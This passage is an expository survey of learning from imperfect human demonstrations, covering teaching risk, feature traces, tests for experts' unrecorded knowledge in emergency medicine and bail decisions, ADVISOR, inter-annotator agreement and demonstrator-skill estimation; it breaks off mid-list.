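Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The best policy goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 per step once it is there. But the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. A policy that goes to the left end and alternates there visits the middle cell equally often, so it matches the demonstration perfectly while earning an average of −0.75.

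A lower-reward demonstration would be safer. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns only 0.25 per step, but the only other fixed policy that matches her in the learner's view alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses only 0.25 per step.

The teaching risk here is 1, because the one cell the learner can recognise has a weight of 0. Teaching the learner to recognise the rightmost cell would lower the risk to 0.77, and then adding the leftmost cell would lower the risk to 0.45.

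The perfect demonstration also appears suboptimal under this learner's features. If the middle cell is good, the teacher should have kept returning to it, and if it is bad, she should not have crossed it on her way from the left. More generally, Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the teaching risk is above 0, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express with its own features. The proof assumes a technical condition on the set of possible policies. A learner that treated its features as sufficient would therefore attribute the disagreement to an error by a faultless teacher, the reverse of the mistake a robot could have made with the coffee cup.

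In simulated grids, learners' results varied less as teaching risk fell. Many learners with a high risk still did well, so the bound is often too pessimistic. Teaching whichever feature lowered the risk most worked better than teaching random features. A robot can't calculate its own teaching risk without knowing the true weights, so it has to rely on an indirect sign, such as a low β, and ask its teacher.

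### Asking a person to teach the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for *feature traces* when its confidence β̂ for a correction falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights.

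The feature should decrease at every step of a trace, so any two points on the trace provide a comparison. A trace with 39 points, the average in the physical tests, gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs, with some tolerance for human imprecision. The robot then adds the feature to its list, returns to the correction it could not explain and updates its reward.

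The comparison method learned a reward directly from full demonstrations that an expert had chosen to be as informative as possible. In three tasks on a real arm, the rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data. In a simulator, 12 people new to the method taught three features with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features were still better than those the comparison method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

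All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the team told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether a person who has just pushed a robot can work out which feature it lacks. Bobu and colleagues assume that she can, because she knows what she was trying to correct. Knowing this won't help if the robot already had the feature, as with distance to the table. She would then use ten traces to teach a near-duplicate, though her version might match what she meant by "close" better than the original formula.

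*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to robots that start with no features. A person teaches the robot one feature at a time before demonstrating the task. This approach usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Asking about a feature that people neglected

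Two papers from 2026 deal with the other half of the problem, a feature that the robot has but the person demonstrated poorly. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, whose robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, replaces the single β with one for each feature:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(ξ)).

A single β falls when a person is careless about any feature, whereas a separate βᵢ for each feature can show which one she neglected. But the formula contains only the product βᵢθᵢ, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ near 0) and one who cares but wasn't paying attention (βᵢ near 0) produce the same demonstrations. The robot has to ask the person whether she cares about the laptop.

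Twelve people tested this on a real arm. They knew all four goals of the task, and the robot started with demonstrations that neglected one of them. The team then collected three more demonstrations per task and measured the change in reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What happened before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot performed the task as it had learned it | −0.016 |
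| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Simply collecting more demonstrations had resolved the confusion over the table, but here it made the reward slightly worse. The gain from naming the feature is small, and part of it may come from the learning step, which gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature. The researchers also chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one.

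This approach would miss the problem with the table if everyone lowered the cup in the same gradual way, because the robot treats consistency as a sign of good teaching.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled. Their robot instead shows two paths that differ mainly in a neglected feature and asks which is better. Before the first question, it keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulation, the resulting reward after five questions was on average 13.0% higher than with a standard method that treats all the demonstrations as equally reliable.

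In a study with 12 people, the learned reward improved with either this starting point or an explanation of which feature to focus on, and it improved most with both. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in a separate group who had moved the arm by hand, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

As in the previous study, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, the robot had to make its own diagnosis and sometimes classified a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded correct information and started with a lower reward, catching up only as it received answers. Both methods also assume that the relevant feature is already on the robot's list, so the robot can't ask about a missing one.

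## Emergency physicians: testing for knowledge that the data do not record

Two patients arrive at an emergency room with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Their records, including test results, are identical, but the physician admits one and sends the other home. She may have learned something by talking to them that nobody recorded, or the difference may have been arbitrary. A policy that gives the same answer for the same record will disagree with her about one of them. The recorded features can't explain her decisions because they are the same for both patients.

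The patients' later outcomes are better evidence. If the physician's choice was arbitrary, the patient she admitted is no more likely to have needed a hospital bed than the one she sent home. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents ExpertTest, a statistical test based on this idea.

### Swapping the decisions for two identical patients

Let X be a patient's recorded features, Y the outcome, and Ŷ the physician's decision, which the test treats as a prediction of Y. The null hypothesis is

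Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that among patients with the same recorded features, knowing the decision does not help to predict the outcome. Unrecorded information violates this hypothesis only if it affects both the decision and the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. The football results were missing from the case files and affected the decisions, but they were only noise.

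Suppose patients A and B have identical records. The physician admits A, who later needs an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, and sends B home, who stays well. She has made no errors. Now swap the two decisions but leave the outcomes as they were. A goes home and B takes up a bed, which makes two errors. Other pairs turn out differently:

| What happened | Errors before the swap | Errors after the swap |
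|---|---|---|
| She admitted the one who needed care and sent the other home | 0 | 2 |
| She sent home the one who needed care and admitted the other | 2 | 0 |
| She admitted only one, but both needed care or neither did | 1 | 1 |
| She made the same decision for both | No change | No change |

A physician who was guessing would produce the first two kinds of pair equally often. ExpertTest checks for this in four steps:

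1. Match the patients into L separate pairs that are as similar as possible in their recorded features.
2. For each pair, toss a fair coin and swap the decisions if it lands heads. This produces one synthetic data set.
3. Repeat the coin tosses to produce K synthetic data sets.
4. Calculate the share of synthetic data sets with fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

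A small p-value means the real decisions fit the outcomes better than chance would explain. The test doesn't require a model of how physicians think or a comparison with any particular algorithm.

### The physicians were less accurate than a simple score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. For X they used the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure that runs from 0 to 23. The inputs include blood pressure, haemoglobin, pulse and whether the patient fainted, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a physician might ask about.

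A patient had an adverse outcome if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% did. The table compares the physicians with rules that admit everyone whose score is above a threshold:

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome whom it admits | Other patients whom it sends home |
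|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold, 7, was right 79% of the time, while the physicians were right only 55% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the physicians' caution. Of the roughly 1,520 patients with an adverse outcome, the physicians sent home about 15, while a threshold of 7 would have sent home about 410. A threshold of 0, which is about as cautious as the physicians, was no more accurate than they were.

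Physicians' caution doesn't affect ExpertTest's comparison, because a swap leaves the number of admissions unchanged. The comparison also doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because any swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one error of each kind.

The team found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical in all nine features. Swapping the decisions within a pair increased the number of errors in 42 pairs, reduced it in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. With 1,000 synthetic data sets, the p-value was below 0.001, which is about as low as that many data sets allow, but the probability can be calculated directly from the counts. If the physicians had been guessing, a swap in each of the 44 informative pairs would have been equally likely to increase or reduce errors, and the chance of 42 or more increases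 would have been less than one in ten billion.

The physicians therefore seem to have used information that no algorithm could extract from these nine features, even though a simple threshold made fewer errors. Alur and colleagues explain how this can happen with a small model:

- Outcome = X + U + noise
- Expert's estimate = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Here only the expert perceives U. An algorithm can use X precisely, while the expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, and adds some noise. Her estimates can be less accurate on average, but they contain information about U that the algorithm lacks. Replacing her would lose that information, but an algorithm that took her decision as an extra input might be able to use it.

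### Limits of the test

The result applies to the physicians as a group. It cannot show which admissions were based on something the physician noticed and which were mistakes, so it can't resolve any particular disagreement between a person and a policy. It could still help a designer choose a default, such as not deleting demonstrations merely because the data can't explain them.

The result also depends on which features X includes. The physicians' extra information could have been elsewhere in the hospital's records, although Alur and colleagues report similar results with other choices of features. For a robot, it might help to run the test twice, first with only the features its policy uses and then with everything its sensors record. If the test detects extra knowledge only in the first run, the policy probably lacks a useful feature that the sensors record. If it detects extra knowledge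 in both runs, the person probably knows something the sensors don't record.

A failure to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that experts know nothing beyond what the data record. With only 100 pairs of patients, the counts were 5 and 1, and the p-value was 0.061.

Many features make the test harder to use because few cases will match exactly. If the cases in a pair differ, the expert may have had a recorded reason to treat them differently, and a fair coin is no longer the right comparison. At a significance level of α, the chance of wrongly crediting the experts with extra knowledge is at most

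α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1),

where ε is the furthest that the correct swap probability for any pair lies from one half. For identical pairs, ε is 0. But with 1,000 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle part of the bound is already 0.63, so the guarantee is worthless. Two camera images from a moving car will practically never be identical.

The test's most serious limit for imitation learning is its assumption that decisions do not affect outcomes. This is roughly plausible in the hospital study, because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure, and the team counted returns to hospital among patients who went home. But admission may itself make a procedure more likely, which would make the physicians look better informed than they were. The problem is much worse in driving, because if a driver hears a siren, brakes and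 avoids a collision, the recorded outcome is the same as if she had braked for no reason.

### When an observer can call a judge's decision a mistake

Experts can know something that the data do not record and still make systematic mistakes. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when an observer can rule out private information as the explanation for a decision. His example is judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial and are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

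A judge who detains someone whom a statistical model rates as safe may have misjudged the risk. But she may also have noticed something in the courtroom, or be unusually reluctant to release certain kinds of defendant. Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, the data can never rule out these alternatives. If every recorded characteristic may affect her preferences, almost any pattern of decisions could reflect them. And since nobody observes what detained defendants would have done, she could in principle have had perfect foresight and detained only those who would have failed to appear.

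Two assumptions make mistakes detectable:

- **Limited preferences.** Only a few named characteristics, such as race and age, affect how the judge weighs a wrongful detention against a wrongful release. Everything else, including what she learns in court, affects only her estimate of the risk.
- **A limit on the unknown risk.** The data must show that the detained defendants could not all have been dangerous to release. In New York, the nearly random assignment of cases to judges provides such a limit.

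Among defendants of the same race and age, the judge should then release those below a single risk threshold and detain those above it, whatever private information she has. So if, for any two groups of these defendants, the failure rate among those released from one group exceeds the failure rate among those detained from the other, she has ranked them wrongly.

An example with invented figures shows how the test works. Suppose a group consists of young defendants of one race with short criminal records. A lenient judge releases 95% of them, and 5% of the whole group go free and fail to appear. She detained the other 5%, so at most 10% of the group would fail to appear if everyone were released. A stricter judge is randomly assigned similar cases, so the same 10% limit applies to his group. He releases 70%, and 4% of the whole group go free and fail to appear. The defendants he detained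 who would have failed to appear therefore make up at most 6% of the group. Since he detained 30% of the group, at most 20% of those he detained would have failed to appear.

Now suppose he also releases some young defendants of the same race with long records, and 35% of them fail to appear. His threshold would have to be at least 35% to justify those releases and at most 20% to justify the detentions, so no private information could make both sets of decisions correct. Fewer defendants would have failed to appear if he had instead released some from the safer group and detained some from the riskier one.

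Rambachan ran this test on the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. Sorting defendants by every recorded characteristic would have produced 134,062 groups with about four cases each, even across the full sample of judges. He therefore trained a model on defendants released by other judges, used it to predict the risk of failing to appear, and compared ten levels of predicted risk. These are the shares of judges who failed the test, after a correction for testing 25 judges at once:

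| What may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| No characteristics | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

Without the correction, the shares were 48% to 56%. Rambachan kept the estimate of at least 20% in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. This estimate is a minimum because judges can make mistakes that the test doesn't detect. The judges who failed tended to treat the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were.

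The test's weak point is its assumption about preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which the data do not record. Suppose that married defendants are more likely to fail to appear and that a judge is reluctant to detain them. Her decisions could fail the test even if she estimated every risk correctly. A failed test therefore shows that either the judge's predictions or the observer's assumption about her preferences is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig also caution that the data predate a 2019 reform that changed when judges could set bail.

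Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test, measuring the results by a weighted average of failures to appear and detentions. Replacing only their decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants did at least as well as keeping the judges' decisions, and improved the worst-case results by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could make the worst-case results up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. A person who makes systematic mistakes in some cases may therefore still decide other cases better than an algorithm would.

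### When nobody tried the alternative

The New York test works because other judges released defendants similar to those a stricter judge detained. Demonstrations from one person don't allow this comparison because they include the results of her actions but not of the actions the policy would have taken instead.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem in theory. A decision maker repeatedly chooses an option, an adviser recommends one, and an observer sees only the result of the decision maker's choice. If both simply choose what they think is best, the observer can't determine whether following the adviser would have led to better results. For example, if a driver always takes the bridge and her adviser always recommends the tunnel, her travel times will be the same whether the tunnel is faster or slower.

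The situation changes if both parties know that an observer is scoring them and care only about winning. Babichenko considers tests that score each round on the choice, the recommendation and the result, and then average the scores. One party has all the other's information and some of its own, and the observer wants to find out which. If they choose simultaneously, such a test can identify the better-informed party in the long run. If one responds to the other's choice, no test of this kind works in general, but one does work when the choice is between a safe option and a risky one and the adviser goes first.

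Even a test that identifies the better-informed party can make decisions much worse, because the decision maker now tries to do well on the test instead of choosing well. With two options, no such test can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half.

Most people who demonstrate a task for a robot aren't competing with it, so the result for people who do their best is more relevant. However, the theorem about the downside of testing is a reason for caution if a company pays demonstrators according to how well their actions score against a policy's suggestions.

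### Copying a teacher who knows more

Many learning systems copy their teachers without testing what the teachers know. In 2021, Weihs, Jain and colleagues, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, showed that this can fail badly even if the teacher makes no mistakes. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy that the learner ends up with the *imitation gap*. If the learner is flexible enough to fit any policy, its action probabilities for an observation o are

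π_IL(o) = average of π_teacher(s) over all states s that look like o to the learner.

The Poisoned Doors example has four doors. The first has a reward of 1 and requires a code, which the learner isn't given but could find by trial and error. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each time, has a reward of 2, and the other two each have a reward of −2. The teacher knows which door is the good one and always opens it. The learner copies the teacher, but its observations don't distinguish the three doors, so it chooses among them at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67.

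A learner without the teacher's knowledge does best by entering the code and collecting the reward of 1. The teacher never does this, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. DAgger won't help either, because the teacher's labels will still be split evenly among the three doors. The learner could copy the teacher first and then practise with rewards. But it would have to unlearn its preference for the three doors, try the first door and find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

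Averaging causes a similar problem for a car whose sensors don't record sound. If its driver brakes for a siren in 5 of 100 moments that are identical in the sensor data, the learned policy will be the same as if those five actions had been slips. Averaging can therefore remove a demonstrator's unrecorded knowledge along with her slips.

The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, copies the teacher only where the learner has enough information to do so. It trains a second, auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using the learner's observations. Wherever this auxiliary policy can't reproduce the teacher's action, the main policy learns mostly from rewards instead. In each state, the quantity to minimise is

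w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward-based loss), with w = exp(−α·d),

where d measures how far the auxiliary policy is from the teacher's and α sets how quickly the weight falls. If the teacher always takes one particular action in a state, w works out as the auxiliary policy's probability of that action, raised to the power α. In Poisoned Doors that probability is one third, so with α = 4 the weight on imitation is 1/81, or about 1%. In a state where the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 95%, the weight is 81%.

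Weihs and colleagues compared families of methods on 13 tasks. The table includes Poisoned Doors and four versions of a grid world in which the learner must cross rivers of lava, where the maximum reward is 1:

| Method | Poisoned Doors | Lava | Lava, partly corrupted teacher | Lava, faulty light switch | Lava, light switch needed once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
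| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Imitation and rewards, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the versions with a light switch, the teacher follows the shortest path whether or not the light is on, so it has no reason to use the switch. Imitation alone fails almost completely in these versions, although it does well in the ordinary one. In another task, the team varied how far the teacher and the learner could see. Learners did better with teachers whose view was closer to their own, so a teacher with less information can be better to copy.

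The advantage was smaller in some realistic environments. When a simulated robot had to find an object in a home, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time after full training, compared with 31.6% for learning from rewards alone, though ADVISOR did much better early in training. Weihs and colleagues note that they mainly tested navigation tasks where a program can quickly calculate the shortest path, and that robotic manipulation and language tasks need further study. ADVISOR also needs rewards and a chance to practise, and a robot that has only recordings has neither.

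ADVISOR gives imitation a low weight when its auxiliary policy can't predict the teacher, whether because the teacher has private information, the teacher acts at random, or the auxiliary policy trained badly. This is sensible for slips and private information, since the learner can't usefully copy either. But a systematic error is often easy to predict. If a driver brakes at every grey utility box, and the boxes are visible on camera, the auxiliary policy learns to brake there too. The weight on imitation then stays close to 1, and the main policy learns the habit.

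## Agreement between demonstrators, and correcting each person's labels

A demonstrator's habits can show up when a second person does the same task. If another driver passes the grey utility boxes at normal speed, that is evidence that the first driver brakes at them out of habit and that a policy that doesn't brake there is right.

A second driver also helps with random slips, which cause 49 of the 68 mismatches in the earlier example of 1,000 states. If the second driver slips as often as the first but independently, both drivers will disagree with the policy in only about 20 of those 68 states, and the policy is at fault in 88% of them.

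Now suppose the first driver also makes a habitual error in 40 more states. A second driver without this habit agrees with the policy in 38 of them. A second driver with the same habit agrees with the policy in none, and the two drivers' agreement looks like strong evidence against the policy, even though the policy was right.

Adding people to a majority vote makes slips less likely to decide the label, but makes a bad habit that most people share more likely to. If three drivers each slip independently in 5% of states, their majority vote is wrong in 0.7% of states. But if 60% of all drivers have the same bad habit, a majority of five randomly chosen drivers will have it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will have it 85% of the time.

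### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of *inter-annotator agreement* is the share of states in which two people give the same label. This can be misleading when one action is much more common than the others. Suppose two drivers label the same 100 states:

| | Second driver continues | Second driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver continues** | 85 | 5 |
| **First driver brakes** | 5 | 5 |

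They agree in 90% of states, but mostly because both nearly always continue. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each driver labelled at random with the same overall rates. Each driver continues in 90% of states and brakes in 10%, so p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Kappa is low here because when one driver brakes, the other brakes only half the time.

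If both drivers braked in half of all states, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Labels were similarly balanced in *ChildGaze* (2026), where two people judged whether children in recordings were collaborating and each answered yes about half the time. They agreed 93% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.86.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a policy's errors occur in rare situations. If the states that call for braking are the ones with ambulances, a policy that never brakes fails in all of them. It still agrees with each driver in 90% of the 100 states, as often as the drivers agree with each other, but its kappa with either driver is 0.

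Rare situations also make kappa unreliable. If both drivers had braked in two more of the disputed states, one where only the first driver braked and one where only the second did, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59. A designer who wants to know whether people agree about ambulances therefore needs many recordings with ambulances, and should report agreement on those separately.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a more general measure:

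α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same state, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two labels from the whole data set. For the two drivers, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. But alpha also works with more than two people and with missing labels. It can also measure disagreement by degree, for example as the squared difference between two steering angles.

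Suppose two drivers' angles differ by 5 degrees in every state, so D_o is 25. Alpha is 0.95 on a winding road, where two randomly drawn angles have an average squared difference of 500, but 0.17 on a nearly straight road, where that average is 30. The same difference between drivers can therefore look like excellent or poor agreement, depending on the road.

### How far people agree about actions

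Most recent studies that measured agreement on actions concern software agents. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether a safety system should allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and they agreed in 85.5%. The team sent the 4,032 disagreements to a further review, along with 932 cases where both people agreed but a model's independent assessment differed. Including those cases was sensible, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss mistakes that both people made.

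People agree well on broad judgements. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people judged whether each action of a computer-using agent served its task and, if not, what kind of departure it was. Their Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.84. *Hippo* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.95 for two people who labelled 200 complete recordings of a web-browsing agent, although the researchers had balanced that sample between two labels. In *ENACT* (2025), people put shuffled images or actions into the right order, a task with definite answers. Their pairwise agreement (α in the paper) was between 0.82 and 0.85.

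Agreement falls as labels become more detailed. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), people classified 90 excerpts from agents' recordings. Kappa was 0.81 for broad types of action but 0.44 for subtypes.

People agree even less about when to step in. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) describes three people who used the same written guidelines to mark where someone should intervene in a sequence of 56 agent actions. The raw agreement below follows from the reported counts:

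| Pair | Actions each person marked | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 6 | 3 | 86% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 8 and 15 | 3 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 6 and 15 | 0 | 63% | −0.18 |

No action was marked by all three people. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the moment when one person takes over from a robot is weak evidence that the robot has just made a mistake. This fits the robot-supervision study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which people responded to a lack of progress rather than to a single bad action.

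### Why demonstrations are hard to compare

Comparable figures for robot demonstrations seem to be rare, partly because two demonstrators seldom visit the same states. If one driver changes lane early and another waits, they are soon in different situations, and a difference between their actions no longer shows that they disagree. *CrowdMAPS* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting several people's action labels for each state that a robot visited. It does so to improve learning without running the robot more often, but researchers could also use such labels to measure agreement.

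Good demonstrators can act differently in the same state. In two of the *CrowdMAPS* tasks, sorting two cubes and pressing several light switches, the order doesn't matter. If everyone chooses the first cube by tossing a coin, any two people will agree half the time and kappa will be 0, although nobody has made a mistake. A low kappa can therefore mean that people are careless or that the task allows several good solutions.

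Agreement is also harder to measure for continuous actions, such as steering angles and arm movements. No two people turn a wheel by exactly the same amount, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. Alpha can take the size of the difference into account, but a 5-degree difference may be harmless on an open road and dangerous beside a wall. Q-values would show which differences matter, but they aren't available.

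The recorded "action" may mean different things in different data sets. According to *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026), some robot data sets record the command the operator sent, while others compute the action afterwards from how far the arm moved. The two values differ when the arm lags behind its commands or pushes against an object. Combining the two kinds of data set could therefore make two people who behaved alike appear to disagree.

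### What six operators of mixed skill taught a robot

Because direct comparison is difficult, some researchers look at how well a policy performs after training on each person's demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected the robomimic dataset for this purpose in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms over the internet, and each gave 50 demonstrations of most tasks. The team classed two people as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse".

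In the Square task, an arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The better operators needed 185 time steps on average, the okay ones 265 and the worse ones 357. The table compares plain behaviour cloning with a version that has a memory of recent observations:

| Training data | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
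| 100 demonstrations, okay operators | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 demonstrations, worse operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and worse combined (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six operators (300) | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator (200) | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Skill matters, since 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator led to better policies than 300 from the mixed group. But adding the worse operators' data to the better operators' lowered the success of plain cloning by 12 points and raised that of cloning with memory by about 7. One likely reason is that memory lets the policy infer from recent movements how the current attempt is going and which approach the operator has taken, so it doesn't have to average over different people's styles.

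Whether demonstrations hurt performance depends on the learner as well as the demonstrator, which makes it harder to blame the demonstrator. Someone who tested only plain behavioral cloning would conclude that the worse operators' data should be removed, even though a different learner benefits from it.

### Estimating skill without known answers

A designer who has many demonstrators may want to know whom to trust in which situations. The Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates people's error rates from repeated labels. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapt this idea to people who visit different states and to tasks with more than one good action. Their method, ILEED, requires no scores or correct answers, only a record of who gave which demonstration. It learns three things together:

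- **A policy, π,** which is its estimate of the best behaviour.
- **A description of each state, f(s),** which is a list of numbers for how much each of several skills matters there.
- **A description of each person, ω_i,** which is a list of numbers for how good she is at each skill.

Nobody names these skills in advance. The expertise of person i in state s is

ρ = σ(f(s) · ω_i),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If there is a fixed set of actions, A, the probability that she chooses action a is

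P(a | s, i) = ρ π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|.

A demonstrator follows the best policy when her expertise is 1 and picks an action at random when it is 0. For continuous actions, lower expertise means that her actions spread more widely around the best ones. Training adjusts the policy and both kinds of description to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose a state has one right and one wrong action. A driver with expertise 0.9 is right 95% of the time, and one with expertise 0.2 is right 60% of the time. If one strong driver brakes and three weak ones continue, a majority vote favours continuing. Under the model, the strong driver's choice multiplies the odds that braking is right by 19, and each weak driver's choice multiplies them by two thirds. If both actions were equally likely to be right at the start, the probability that braking is right becomes about 85%.

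ILEED estimates each person's expertise from how well their actions match a policy that explains everyone's behaviour, so it can't detect a mistake that most people share. If most drivers brake at utility boxes, the policy that best explains the recordings also brakes there, and the few drivers who correctly keep going look unskilled. A driver who responds to a siren that no one else hears would look unskilled for the same reason. The model also treats every error as a random choice, so it can't represent one driver's consistent preference for a particular wrong action.

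Harmless variety can also look like a lack of skill. Suppose an obstacle can be passed on either side, and experts go left 75% of the time and right 25%. The model fits these figures perfectly if the best policy also goes left 75% of the time and everyone has an expertise of 1, or if the best policy always goes left and everyone has an expertise of only 0.5.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that the data can rule out such false explanations under certain conditions. One is that the learner already has the correct state descriptions. Another is that these descriptions overlap, so a person's expertise in one state depends on her expertise in others. The model then can't lower everyone's expertise at the obstacle without also predicting errors elsewhere. In practice, ILEED has to learn the state descriptions. Beliaev and colleagues list this as a limitation, especially if demonstrators leave part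 of the environment unexplored.

### How well the skill estimates worked

ILEED's per-state estimates were most useful in a simulated test with three consecutive tasks. Each of three programmed demonstrators was an expert in one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED's policy combined their strengths, scoring 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators instead chose the best action half the time in their weak tasks, the best of them scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86.

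Only this one of the four main experiments estimated expertise separately for each state. In the others, Beliaev and colleagues found that a single number per person worked as well. One of these used chess endings with only kings and pawns, from games between players in five rating groups. Estimated expertise rose with each rating group, from 0.9207 in the lowest to 0.9329 in the highest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001.

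On the robomimic data for the Square task, ILEED's average success rate was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. But the pattern of the gains is odd for a method that works by telling skilled people from unskilled ones:

| Operators in the training data | Gain from ILEED over cloning with memory |
|---|---|
| One skill level | 6.7 to 8.0 points |
| Two skill levels | 3.3 to 4.0 points |
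| All three skill levels | 0 points |

ILEED helped most when the operators had similar skill, and not at all with the full mixture. The figures are averages over only three training runs, and the sets with one skill level are also the smallest, which leaves more room for improvement. Even so, the results only weakly support the idea that the gains came from identifying the better operators.

Results from a grid world with moving obstacles raise the same doubt. When all ten simulated demonstrators followed a trained policy 99% of the time, plain cloning scored 0.63 and ILEED scored 0.94. The demonstrators did not differ in skill, so some of ILEED's advantage must come from something other than detecting such differences.

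### Correcting labels when the right answers are available

A more direct way to learn how someone errs is to have them label situations whose correct labels are already known. MIND MELD, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does this for people who correct a robot's actions.

The method addresses the problem that Laskey and colleagues found in their robot-arm test, where DAgger-style labels (which they call *robot-centred* sampling) led to worse policies than demonstrations (*human-centred* sampling) did.

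The labellers in that test watched videos at half speed and marked corrections with a mouse, so they never saw what their corrections would have done. The resulting policies also predicted held-out data less accurately, with an average error in the arm's extension of 3.4 mm, against 2.1 mm. But with a perfect simulated supervisor, robot-centred sampling did better with a simple linear policy and equally well with a more flexible one. So it would help to keep the robot-centred approach, which covers the states the robot reaches, and correct the human labels.

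Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, tried this with 34 people. In 2022, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, followed with a larger study. The method has five steps:

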